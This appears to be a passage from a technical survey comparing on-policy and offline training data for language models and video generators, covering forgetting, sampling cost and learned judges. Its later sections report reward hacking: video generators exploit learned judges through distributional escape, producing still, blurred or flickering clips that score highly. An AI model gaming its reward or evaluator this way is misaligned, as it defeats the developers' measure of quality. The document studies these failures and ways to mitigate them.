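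To compare the runs fairly, they plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two models give to an output. It is zero if the models are identical, and it grows as they move apart. For the same amount of movement, online training generally won more often, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. The gap was widest for summarisation and helpfulness. They then tested five explanations:

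| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data are more varied | Trained offline on all the pairs from an online run, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on chat |
| Stored answers are too poor | Trained offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Slightly better than the starting model, with a low win rate |
| Offline policies can't tell good answers from bad | Compared each policy's accuracy on stored pairs with its win rate | Offline policies were more accurate (60–70%, against under 50% for online ones) but wrote worse answers |
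| The contrastive loss is at fault | Imitated the better answer in each pair and ignored the other | The gap remained on two of three tasks |
| The policies are too small | Trained policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

Data close to the starting model did help. Pairs in which the starting model had written at least one answer worked better than pairs from two later, stronger policies.

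The case against the first explanation has since weakened. In the same study, shuffled online data matched online training when the policy only imitated the better answers, and came closer to matching it on two of three tasks when the policies were larger. Two years later, in a related experiment, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026, *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*) collected the successful rollouts from GRPO runs and trained fresh copies of the starting model to imitate them, either in the original order or shuffled. In all six combinations of model and task, the copies trained on shuffled rollouts lost less of what they had learned, and in four they also had higher final accuracy.

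The loss function probably explains the difference. Imitating a correct solution is useful at any point in training, but training against a bad answer helps mainly while the model would still give it. If so, the timing of on-policy data matters more for methods that learn from rejected outputs than for SFT.

### Forgetting

A model that learns a new task can lose earlier abilities and its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Since 2025, this risk has been one of the main arguments for on-policy data.

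Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They ran dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The GRPO models kept nearly all their old abilities, while the SFT models lost old abilities as they improved on the new task. The same pattern appeared when OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, learned to pick up a can in simulation.

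GRPO might cause less forgetting than SFT because it uses the model's own outputs or because it learns from failures. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these explanations by testing two more methods. One trained the model to imitate only its own correct answers, and it caused as little forgetting as GRPO. The other used correct and incorrect answers from outside sources, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The difference in forgetting therefore came from the source of the data.

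Their explanation is that most tasks have many good solutions, and on-policy training finds one near the starting model because it only reweights outputs the model already produces. SFT pulls the model towards whichever solution the demonstrator used. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification problem and 71% in the language models. In the small problem, they could also calculate the ideal demonstrations, meaning the perfectly accurate labels closest to the model's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

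In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with larger models. Their SFT data were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives, in percentage points, the gain on the training task and the average drop on the other tasks, which included two safety benchmarks. A negative drop is a slight improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
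|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting caused by SFT. However, the model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data.

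*Retaining by Doing* reports that SFT still caused severe forgetting when the training data were correct answers the starting model had written before training. When the current model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, there was little or no forgetting, and the gain was at least comparable to that of SFT on the larger model's answers. When sampling is slow or expensive, a few rounds of it may therefore give most of this benefit of on-policy data.

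Later work generally finds the same effect. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models lost a negligible amount of their instruction-following ability after further reinforcement learning. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on machine-written explanations, using the same task pool for both. Reinforcement learning did better on every held-out reasoning task for one model, and on 9 of 11 for another.

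Researchers agree less about the cause. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that SFT disrupted more of the existing circuits in a 3-billion-parameter model, though it also learned the new task faster. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a theory, for a very simple model, that even correct demonstrations cause forgetting because the learner also copies their style. If so, having the model reword the demonstrations, as Zhao and colleagues did, would probably prevent only some of the forgetting.

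### What sampling would never find

The conservatism that protects old abilities also limits new ones. Leaving out constants, the expected updates of the two approaches are

$$\text{on-policy: } \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, A(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \qquad\quad \text{imitation: } \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where *A* is the advantage and *q* is the distribution of the demonstrations. In on-policy training, an output's influence is proportional to how often the model already produces it. In imitation, it depends on how often the demonstrator does. A brilliant solution that the model would never write has no effect on the first sum and full effect on the second.

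A penalty for drifting from the reference tightens this limit, because the ideal policy can raise an output's probability above its reference value only by the factor exp(*r*/β). With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, this factor can't exceed about 22,000. Even perfect training would therefore raise a probability of one in a billion to at most about one in 45,000.

Without the penalty there is no such ceiling, but the model still has to find the solution by chance. If one rollout in 10,000 succeeds and each costs $26.54, the first success would cost about $265,000 on average, far more than almost any demonstration. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the model could not solve some problems even after reading a solution, so the only correct text available for those problems came from outside the model.

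In the table of gains above, both models gained about 7 points more on instruction following from the 70-billion-parameter model's answers than from their own samples. On Countdown, they learned far more from their own samples, probably because a program can check the answer and the models could already reach some of the targets.

A model trained on-policy can also lose the ability to solve problems it once solved. Shen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Progress had largely stopped within 150 updates, with 31.8% of test puzzles solved. The model no longer produced any correct attempts at some puzzles it had solved earlier, so all attempts in each group for those puzzles received the same reward and gave no training signal. Allowing 64 attempts per puzzle did not raise the score, so the model solved a given puzzle either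 reliably or not at all.

Storing successful rollouts and having the model imitate some of them at each update fixed this, and the model reached 58.6%. The stored rollouts were off-policy by the time they were reused, but they needed no importance weights because the model only imitated them. The benefit was smaller elsewhere, and accuracy fell by about a point on one of eight combinations of model and task. On mathematics and coding, ordinary GRPO made single attempts succeed more often than before training, but the model solved a smaller share of problems when given 64 attempts. Replaying stored successes prevented much of that loss.

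On-policy training causes much less forgetting of unrelated abilities than SFT on outside data does, but it can narrow what the model can do within the trained task. Including some older data helps prevent this narrowing.

### When each source should win

On-policy feedback should do best on long tasks where mistakes are common but recoverable, since the model needs to practise recovering from its own errors. It requires a model that already succeeds some of the time and a grader that can recognise success. Its advantage is larger if the developer cares about abilities outside the task, as with a general assistant that has to stay safe while it learns to book meetings.

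Demonstrations from people or stronger models should work better than the model's own samples when its success rate is close to zero, or when a failed attempt would be dangerous. They cause less forgetting if they resemble what the model might have done itself. They also suit short tasks, because errors have little time to compound. In the example with a 1% error rate, the bound on the extra cost is 1 for ten steps, which many developers could accept, and 100 for a hundred steps.

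Demonstrations don't always have the advantage when the best policy is far from the reference. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), stored preferences did worse than online learning in that situation. But this was a bandit problem, in which the learner makes one choice at a time from a limited set and can try the alternatives. A language model can't try every possible text, nor can a robot try every movement.

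The model's own stored rollouts are the best compromise while the model has changed little. A reasonable limit is to stop reusing them when the effective sample size falls below half the batch size, though successful rollouts remain useful for replay after that. Stored preference pairs are riskier because they don't stop the model from drifting towards outputs that nobody compared. Fresh samples can reveal that drift even if nobody judges them.

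These sources also work in sequence. A few demonstrations can raise the success rate from zero to the 2–3% that makes on-policy training practical, and on-policy training can then replace the demonstrator's habits with ones that suit the model. On-policy training can also come first. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, it matched that model's accuracy and forgot as little. A developer who has run the slow rollouts once may therefore be able to train further copies of the same starting model with SFT alone.

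## Video generators: cheaper samples and stored preferences

For a video generator, nearly all the cost of on-policy feedback comes from generating clips and training on them. Developers can use less compute to generate each new clip, or they can train on stored clips that people have already compared.

### From noise to a clip

A diffusion model removes noise step by step from a compressed version of the video, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into frames. In flow matching, a common variant, a neural network receives the noisy latent *x_t* and the prompt *c* and predicts a velocity *v*, which gives the direction of the next step:

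$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\,\Delta t$$

Here *t* falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished latent). The same starting noise and prompt always lead to the same clip. GRPO, however, needs random actions with known probabilities, such as a language model's choice of tokens. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which brought the method to these models in 2025, therefore add a little fresh noise at each step. The next latent then follows a normal distribution, and its log-probability is

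$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-\Delta t} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2 \Delta t} + \text{constant}$$

where σ_t sets the amount of added noise. The mean μ_θ is the ordinary step plus a correction that keeps the overall distribution of clips the same. Training can now raise the probability of the steps that led to better clips.

The judge normally scores only the finished clip, so comparing eight attempts at a prompt means running the whole denoising process eight times. Liu and colleagues' image method, DenseGRPO, also scores a rough preview at every step. This helps identify which steps mattered but doesn't shorten the runs.

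### The cost of one update

The sampling cost of one update is

$$C_{\text{sample}} = P \times G \times N \times c_{\text{step}}$$

where *P* is the number of prompts, *G* the group size, *N* the number of denoising steps per clip and *c*_step the cost of one step. The update itself costs *P* × *G* × *S* × *c*_train, where *S* is the number of steps per clip that the developer trains on.

In *SPOTLIGHT*, Lai, An and colleagues (2026) timed sampling and updating for Qwen-Image, an image generator with 20 billion parameters. Each update used 32 prompts, 16 images per prompt and 20 denoising steps per image, for a total of 10,240 steps. On four GPUs, sampling and updating each took about half of the time.

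The images in a batch finish at almost the same time because each takes the same number of steps. Diffusion models therefore lose little time waiting for the slowest rollout, a delay that pushes developers of agents towards using stale data.

The compute per step depends heavily on the size of the clip. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), the Open-Sora Team's report on an open video model, found that training on 129-frame videos was 40 times slower at 768 pixels than at 256. The larger frames have only nine times as many pixels, but the network compares every part of a video with every other part, so the computation grows faster than the number of pixels.

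### Training on fewer steps

MixGRPO reduces *S*. It adds noise and trains only within a short window of consecutive denoising steps, and runs the other steps deterministically. The window moves along the denoising process as training proceeds.

The model still has to generate each clip in full, which limits the saving. In *LeanGRPO*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on every denoising step, and the updates took about three quarters of the run's time. Even if the updates had taken no time, the run would have been only about four times faster.

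*Flash-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains on a single step per clip. A simple version of this did not improve Wan2.1, an open video model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model's average score from a learned judge was 4.67 before training and 4.64 after.

One cause was that clips in the same group had their random step at different points in denoising. When the noise enters affects the score, so the advantages no longer measured only how well the model had done. He and colleagues gave all clips in a group the same random step and varied only the starting noise, which raised the score to 5.31.

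The size of the gradient also depends on the step, through the factor

$$\lambda(t) = \sqrt{\Delta t}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t} + \frac{1-t}{2t}\,\sigma_t\right)$$

For example, with σ_t fixed at 1, λ is about ten times as large at *t* = 0.05 as at *t* = 0.95. Dividing the gradient by λ gives each step the same weight. This stabilized training and brought the score to 5.42.

He et al. report that training with Flash-GRPO cost a sixth as much as with Flow-GRPO. Cheaper updates probably can't explain the whole saving, so some of it must come from learning more per update. Flow-GRPO was also unstable in their runs and peaked at about 5.1. They stopped that comparison halfway through the planned schedule because of the expense, so it doesn't show which method would do better with a large budget.

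### Generating fewer clips

*Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces *G* from eight to two. With ordinary noise, two clips generated from the same prompt differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute a difference in score to any particular choice. The paper's method puts the randomness inside the network instead.

The network's attention layers normally let every part of the video draw on every other part. During one denoising step, the method divides the video into blocks and randomly hides some blocks from others, though blocks that the model already attends to strongly are more likely to stay visible. It produces two clips from the same prompt and starting noise that differ only in what was hidden, so comparing their scores shows which mask was better. Training then adjusts the attention parameters to favour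 that mask. After training, the developer removes the masks and runs the model normally.

They compared this method with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO on Wan2.2, a video model with 5 billion parameters. All three methods used 64 prompts per update and the same learned judge. Before this training, the model scored 5.29.

| Method | Clips generated | GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per clip | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
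| DanceGRPO, 50 updates | 25,600 | 102.3 | 14.4 | 5.32 |
| Flow-GRPO, 40 updates | 20,480 | 75.4 | 13.3 | 6.63 |
| Routing Policy Optimization, 50 updates | 6,400 | 25.4 | 14.3 | 7.82 |

Every method used roughly the same compute per clip, so the saving came from generating fewer clips. The per-clip figures are similar partly by coincidence. Routing Policy Optimization trains on one step per clip instead of the two used by the other methods, but it ran on slower software because the others' faster package doesn't support its masks. The compute totals also include start-up, validation and saving the model.

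Small groups alone don't explain the result, because Flow-GRPO with groups of two, which uses the same number of clips, gained only 1.28 points in 50 updates. The attention scores matter less than the description suggests, since the gain was still about 2.6 points when Shen and colleagues shuffled them.

The advantage disappears with more compute. Flow-GRPO reached 8.42 after 40,960 clips, which would take about 150 GPU-hours at its usual rate. The headline run was also the better of two runs. On VBench, a separate test of 16 aspects of video quality, that run scored 82.0 and the untrained model scored 81.6, but the uncertainty interval for the difference just includes zero.

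At the $5 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for Yao and He's coding run, each of these clips cost about 2 cents, a third of the price of one coding rollout. They had only 13 frames, about half a second of video, and used 10 denoising steps, compared with 50 for the VBench clips. The feedback is on-policy, but only for a shortened version of the task, so it can't penalise defects that appear later in a longer video, such as a face that changes after three seconds.

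BranchGRPO, which Liu and colleagues also cover, saves computation by running the early denoising steps once and then splitting the result into several clips. It took 55% less training time than DanceGRPO, and a variant that branches only at critical steps was 4.7 times faster.

Lai and colleagues used cheaper GPUs instead. Cloud providers rent out spare GPUs at a discount of 69–77% but can reclaim them at short notice. While the main GPUs update the model, the spare ones run its previous version to find starting noise that leads to very good or very bad images. The updated model then generates the training images from that noise, so it still trains on its own images. In tests on Qwen-Image, this cut the total cost by a factor of 1.4 to 6.4.

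### Avoiding repeated work

Most GRPO software for diffusion models runs the denoising steps twice. During sampling, it discards the intermediate results because keeping them would take too much memory. Once it has the scores, it repeats the steps it will train on and records what it needs to compute the gradient.

Wang and colleagues avoid the repetition in two ways. One version simply keeps the intermediate results until the scores arrive, which on Wan2.2 exhausted the memory at the sixth recorded step. The other computes each clip's gradient during sampling as if the advantage were 1, then multiplies it by the real advantage *A_i*. This gives the right answer because every recorded step in a clip has the same advantage:

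$$g_i = -A_i \sum_{t \in \mathcal{S}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x^i_{t-\Delta t} \mid x^i_t, c)$$

where 𝒮 is the set of recorded steps. The extra memory is one full gradient per GPU, however many steps the developer records.

On Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters, the second version reached the target score in 9.7 hours instead of 13.0, a speed-up of 1.34. The largest speed-up in any test was 1.83, on an image model. Some of the gain comes from exchanging gradients between GPUs once per update instead of after every step.

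The method works only if the model hasn't changed between sampling and updating. A developer who reuses clips for a second update has to recompute them, so this saving is a reason to stay strictly on-policy.

### From four GPU-days to hundreds

The DanceGRPO run on Wan2.2 took 4.3 GPU-days. He et al. write that aligning a 14-billion-parameter model typically takes "hundreds of GPU days per experiment", but they give no breakdown. Differences in scale are enough to account for the gap between these figures. The table starts from the DanceGRPO run and assumes that GPU time grows in proportion to model size and latent size.

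| Change | Factor | Running total in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Measured run: 5 billion parameters, 13 frames, 50 updates | – | 4.3 |
| 14 billion parameters | 2.8 | 12 |
| Five-second clips at 24 frames a second | 7.75 | 92 |
| 120 updates, the schedule originally planned | 2.4 | 222 |

At $5 per GPU-hour, 222 GPU-days cost about $27,000, or about 43 cents per clip. The true total could be several times higher, since the compute needed rises faster than the size of the clip. The estimate per clip is still far below the $26.54 that Artificial Analysis reported for one benchmark task with a frontier agent.

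*Open-Sora 2.0* reports that training its video model cost $200,000, for 4,160 GPU-days at $2 per GPU-hour. The team spent $107,500 on learning from low-resolution video, $18,400 on adding the ability to start from an image, and $73,700 on high resolution. Lai and colleagues cite the total as an example of what reinforcement learning on video models costs, but none of it was spent on alignment. The total also excludes the cost of the open image model that the team started from. At the same price per GPU-hour, the 222 GPU-days above would cost about $11,000, or 5% as much.

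Large developers may spend far more on alignment. Lai and colleagues cite a report that frontier laboratories use thousands of GPUs to post-train their video models.

### Learning from stored pairs

Flow-DPO doesn't generate any clips during training. It uses stored pairs of clips in which people have marked the better one. The DPO formula needs the probability of each complete clip, which a diffusion model can't compute directly, so methods of this kind use the denoising error instead. The developer adds noise to a stored clip and measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct one. If *E*_θ is the squared error of the model in training and *E*_ref that of the frozen reference, then up to a constant

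$$h(y) \approx E_{\text{ref}}(y) - E_\theta(y)$$

This replaces the log-ratio *h*(*y*) in the DPO loss. Training makes the model better at denoising the preferred clip relative to the rejected one.

Training on stored pairs takes much less computation than sampling new clips. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a paper on a rival method, explains that Flow-DPO trains at a single noise level at a time. A pair therefore needs four runs of the network, two for the model and two for the reference. Generating a group of eight clips with ten denoising steps each takes 80 runs before the update begins. The developer also collects the pairs only once and can reuse them for other models, though they become less representative of a model's outputs as it improves.

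Offline training can also use groups larger than pairs. Group-level Direct Reward Optimization (GDRO) applies group scores to image generators and can train entirely on stored images, so the developer has to generate the images only once.

*TeleBoost* (2026), the TeleBoost Team's report on post-training video generators, notes that training on pairs takes a lot of memory because it computes gradients for two clips at once. The team therefore did most of this training on short or low-resolution clips, such as two seconds at 480p. Using stored data can lead to the same reduction in clip length or resolution as generating fresh samples.

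### A comparison on one model

*Diffusion-DRF* compares several methods on the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1, using the same training data and 16 GPUs. Two of them need neither groups nor stored pairs. Both rely on the judge being a neural network, which lets the developer calculate how each part of a clip should change to raise the score and pass that information back through the last few denoising steps. Each clip therefore provides a more detailed correction than the single number GRPO gets.

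The table's VideoAlign method does this with a reward model trained on human preferences. Diffusion-DRF uses a general vision-language model, which answers questions about whether the clip matches the prompt, obeys physics and looks good. The last column shows how each method's best checkpoint scored on VBench-2.0, a harder successor to VBench.

| Method | Seconds per update | Updates | GPU-hours | VBench-2.0 |
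|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | – | 52.99 |
| VideoAlign | 22.5 | 500 | 50 | 53.55 |
| Flow-GRPO | 75.0 | 500 | 167 | 50.64 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 23.7 | 1,500 | 158 | 55.38 |
| Flow-DPO | no clips generated | – | not reported | 50.27 |

Flow-GRPO's updates took more than three times as long as those of the two gradient methods, because it has to generate a group of clips for each prompt. Diffusion-DRF's total training time was about the same as Flow-GRPO's only because Diffusion-DRF kept improving for longer.

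Flow-GRPO and Flow-DPO both scored below the untrained model and differed by only 0.4 points. Fresh clips were barely better than stored ones here, but changing how the model received the judge's verdict made a difference of several points. This fits the concern that a generator can exploit a weak judge, which fresh sampling does not prevent.

The evidence for Diffusion-DRF, the winning method, is narrower than it looks in the table. Its designers ran the comparison, and their human study compared it only with the untrained model. Viewers preferred Diffusion-DRF in 29% of comparisons and the untrained model in 17%, and called the rest ties. The method also needs a matching real video for each training prompt, and the gain disappeared without those videos.

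### What developers report

*TeleBoost* gives a full recipe that uses both routes. The team starts with SFT to make the model stable and controllable, then runs GRPO on fresh clips and finishes with DPO. They list the high cost of rollouts first among the difficulties of video post-training and say this makes naive reinforcement learning impractical, so they made it more efficient. For example, the judges run on the same GPUs that generate the clips, so those GPUs don't sit idle while another machine scores the results.

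The team says it used DPO for a different reason, to capture qualities such as cinematic pacing and composition that are hard to reduce to a score. Some of the DPO data even requires new samples, because the team has the model generate clips after GRPO and uses other models to rank them. The team also adds rankings by human experts, and pairs in which the rejected clip is a good video that the team has reversed, shuffled or frozen. These spoilt copies take almost no compute to make, but they probably teach the model less than its own mistakes do, because a model that has already been through SFT and GRPO would rarely generate a reversed video.

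Among other developers' reports, *Open-Sora 2.0* includes no preference training, online or offline, in its training stages. Meituan's 2025 report on its LongCat-Video model, however, is the source of the method He and colleagues used to turn frame scores into advantages, which suggests that Meituan also trained on fresh, scored clips.

*Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of post-training, says that explicit reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback is still relatively uncommon for video because stable, detailed rewards are hard to design for long, complex clips. A single score for a whole clip gives little information about which of its many denoising steps went wrong. Cheaper sampling would let developers average over more clips, but it wouldn't solve that problem.

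## Learned judges of video and how generators exploit them

Suppose a rater earns $20 an hour and takes 15 seconds to watch and rate a five-second clip. Each rating then costs about 8 cents, well below the 43 cents of computing per clip estimated above for a 14-billion-parameter model. Rating every clip in that run, with 512 clips in each of 120 updates, would take 256 hours and cost about $5,100.

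Money alone therefore doesn't rule out human ratings for a single large run, but delay is a bigger problem. Each update would have to wait for about two hours of rating work, so keeping the GPUs busy would require dozens of raters on call day and night. People also disagree about clips, so one rating per clip isn't enough. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026), a paper on video reward models, says cost and inconsistency limit the collection of human preferences. Developers usually collect the ratings once and train a judge to predict them.

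### From human comparisons to a score

VideoReward, which later papers often call VideoAlign, is a typical judge. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts, using 12 video models. Hired annotators compared 182,000 pairs of clips, each pair made from the same prompt by two different models. They rated visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt separately, marking the better clip or a tie for each.

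The judge is a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters that gives each clip a score *r* for each of these qualities. Its training extends the usual preference formula to allow for ties:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A \text{ wins}) - P(B \text{ wins})$$

With θ = 5, the value they used, equal scores give a 67% chance of a tie, and a two-point lead gives a 60% chance of a win and a 38% chance of a tie. A judge trained without ties often gave clearly different scores to clips that the annotators considered equal.

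The judge processes only two frames per second. This saves computation, but the judge misses any flicker that comes and goes between those frames.

### Judges go out of date

A judge is trained on clips from the generators that existed when its developers collected the data. The VideoReward paper tested three judges on pairs of videos from older generators, which made two-second clips, and on pairs from newer ones. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people, excluding ties.

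| Judge | Older generators | Newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% |
| Guessing | 49.8% | 50.3% |

VideoScore, which learned from early clips, did no better than guessing on the newer ones. But accuracy also depends on the type of comparison. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) paired clips that people had passed for physics and body shape with clips that people had failed. On pairs from still newer generators, such as Veo 3, VideoScore was right 67% of the time, probably because gross failures are easier to detect than small differences between good clips. Genre matters too. *Video Generation Models* describes a separate judge for anime, which its developers built because general judges missed problems with style and character consistency.

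The judge's data are therefore off-policy, like stored preference pairs. The mismatch grows with every update because the generator moves towards whatever the judge scores highest.

### A judge that reads the latent

Most judges score finished frames, so the developer has to decode every latent first. A latent reward model skips this step by scoring the noisy latent directly. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the generator itself, the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1. This model converts features from the generator's eighth block into a score between 0 and 1. It gave the preferred clip the higher score in 76.4% of held-out pairs.

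They then froze the judge's parameters and trained the generator to raise the score, passing the gradient back through the last denoising step. The video began to blur after about 15 updates, showed grid-like patterns by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100, while the score levelled off near 0.95. In the paper's opening example, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.86 as the clips lost detail.

Training the generator to imitate stored clips at the same time slowed the damage but didn't stop it:

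| Updates | Score of generated clips | Score of stored clips | Clips with clear motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 68% | 67.9 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 54% | 67.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 28% | 64.2 |

Su and colleagues call the cause distributional escape. Within a few hundred updates, the generated clips had moved to a part of the feature space where the judge had no training examples and its scores happened to be uniformly high. In a larger sample, generated and stored clips hardly overlapped, with only 1.3% of a clip's nearest neighbours coming from the other group.

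The generator learns to exploit the judge quickly because no decoder separates them, and a small change to a latent can change the score. The judge also takes the generator's own features as input, so each update to the generator changes that input.

### Updating the judge with the generator

CORE keeps retraining the judge on the generator's latest output. Before each generator update, the judge takes ten training steps, each on a freshly generated latent *x̂* and two stored clips for the same prompt, a preferred one *x*⁺ and a rejected one *x*⁻:

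$$L_{\text{judge}} = -\log \sigma\big(\ell(x^+) - \ell(\hat{x})\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma\big(\ell(x^+) - \ell(x^-)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the judge's score before it passes through the logistic function. The first term lowers the score of the new output relative to the preferred clip. With that term alone, the judge would learn only to tell stored clips from generated ones, so the second term makes it rank good stored clips above bad ones.

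The generator then takes one step to reduce max(0, ℓ(*x*⁺) − ℓ(*x̂*)). This term is zero once the new output scores as high as the preferred clip, which happened on 44% of steps, so an extreme score doesn't reduce it any further. Two other terms pull the generator's features towards those of the preferred clip and keep it imitating stored video.

This scheme samples new clips on-policy but labels them all as worse than the stored clip, without rating them. If the generator produced a better clip, the judge would still learn to score it lower, so the stored clips limit how far the method can improve the generator.

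The next table gives the results on VBench. The average covers six measures, including the two shown.

| Training | Clips with clear motion | Image quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Fixed judge, step 500 | 67% | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Updated judge with a fixed target score, step 300 | 90% | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| The same run, step 750 | 19% | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| CORE, main result | 87% | 64.4 | 84.1 |
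| CORE, two runs listed in the appendix | 82% and 85% | 61.2 and 61.5 | 81.0 and 81.4 |

Updating the judge wasn't enough by itself, because training kept pushing the generator toward a fixed target score it could never reach, until most clips stood still. CORE stayed stable at the checkpoints reported, but the size of its benefit is doubtful. Its main result doesn't match either of the full-method runs in the appendix, and those runs scored no higher on average than the untrained model. Stopping the simpler run at step 300 would have given almost the same average as the main result.

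The whole run took about 8 GPU-hours, or $40 at $5 per GPU-hour, which is cheap partly because the model is small. Ten extra samples per judge-and-generator cycle would cost far more with a large model and long clips. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn of a more general risk, that models and judges which adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots.

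### Still clips, blur and false texture

Training against a learned judge often produces still video, because stillness avoids many mistakes. A hand that doesn't move can't bend the wrong way, and frames that barely change score well for consistency. In the collapsed run above, the scores for consistency and smoothness went up.

Human labels can also be biased towards clips with little motion. *DenseDPO* (2025) reports that annotators tend to favour slow clips without artefacts over lively clips with some artefacts. It also tested the judge VisionReward by replacing each clip with copies of a single frame, and VisionReward scored these frozen versions much higher than the originals.

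Training can reduce motion even without a learned judge. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an image-to-video model to imitate real clips, with no reward, and the model's score for the amount of motion halved. On a second model, imitation reduced the share of favourable answers to VisionReward's motion questions from 45% to 37%, but raised the total VisionReward score from 3.57 to 3.75. Only 8 of VisionReward's 64 questions are about motion, while 36 are about appearance.

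False texture is a different failure, in which fine patterns or flicker pass for detail or movement. One of Ye and colleagues' judges measured motion between neighbouring frames, and the generator could score well by making surfaces flicker. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar problem in image generators, where pictures with many artefacts earned high scores under a wide range of rewards.

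### An adversarial judge of motion

SHIFT replaces human comparisons with real video. Its two judges learn to distinguish real clips from generated ones by their motion alone. One starts from the quantity

$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u} \cdot \nabla I$$

where *I* is the brightness of a pixel and **u** is its estimated velocity. If an object simply moves, δ is close to zero, whereas flicker makes it large. Rewarding a small δ directly produced blurred, static clips, so the judge learns what δ normally looks like in real video. The other judge follows 1,024 points through the whole clip, which makes flicker less useful to the generator.

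The generator learns from its own clips, weighted by their advantage, and also imitates real clips. Ye and colleagues keep retraining the judges on the generator's recent output. With fixed judges, the reward kept rising while the VBench score fell from 84.76 at the seventh pass to 81.90 at the ninth. With updated judges, the VBench score stayed between 84.6 and 84.8.

As with CORE, the main benefit was stability. The final model scored 84.69, only 0.28 more than the untrained one, and training with fixed judges had done as well until the seventh pass. The approach also treats real footage as the ideal, which is reasonable for motion but wouldn't teach a model to refuse a harmful request.

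Ye and colleagues write that developers using standard on-policy methods for high-resolution video "cannot afford frequent online sampling, yet cannot train stably without it". SHIFT therefore trains on each batch of generated clips ten times. Generating new clips twice as often made little difference to the results. Each pass took 2.5 times as long as plain imitation, compared with 19 times for Flow-GRPO.

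### Cleaner labels

SoliReward asks annotators to judge one clip at a time instead of comparing pairs. They decide whether the clip passes or fails on a specific criterion, such as whether bodies keep their shape. In a test with five annotators, raw agreement was 77.3%, against 54.7% for pairwise comparisons. Agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.35 to 0.49, which is still only moderate.

Any passing clip can then form a pair with any failing one, even from a different prompt. Lian and colleagues also pair passing clips with each other and treat them as ties, with the loss

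$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This is smallest when the two scores are equal. It discourages the judge from scoring a few good clips far above the rest because of an irrelevant feature, which the generator would then learn to copy. Two failing clips don't count as a tie, since one may be much worse than the other.

They trained Tencent's HunyuanVideo with several versions of the judge:

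| Pairs used to train the judge | Judge's accuracy | How natural people look (VBench-2.0) | Motion quality (VideoReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video training | – | 84.3 | −0.10 |
| Pass–fail | 77.6% | 86.9 | 0.17 |
| Pass–fail and all ties | 77.8% | 87.0 | 0.07 |
| Pass–fail and pass–pass ties | 78.3% | 90.0 | 0.33 |

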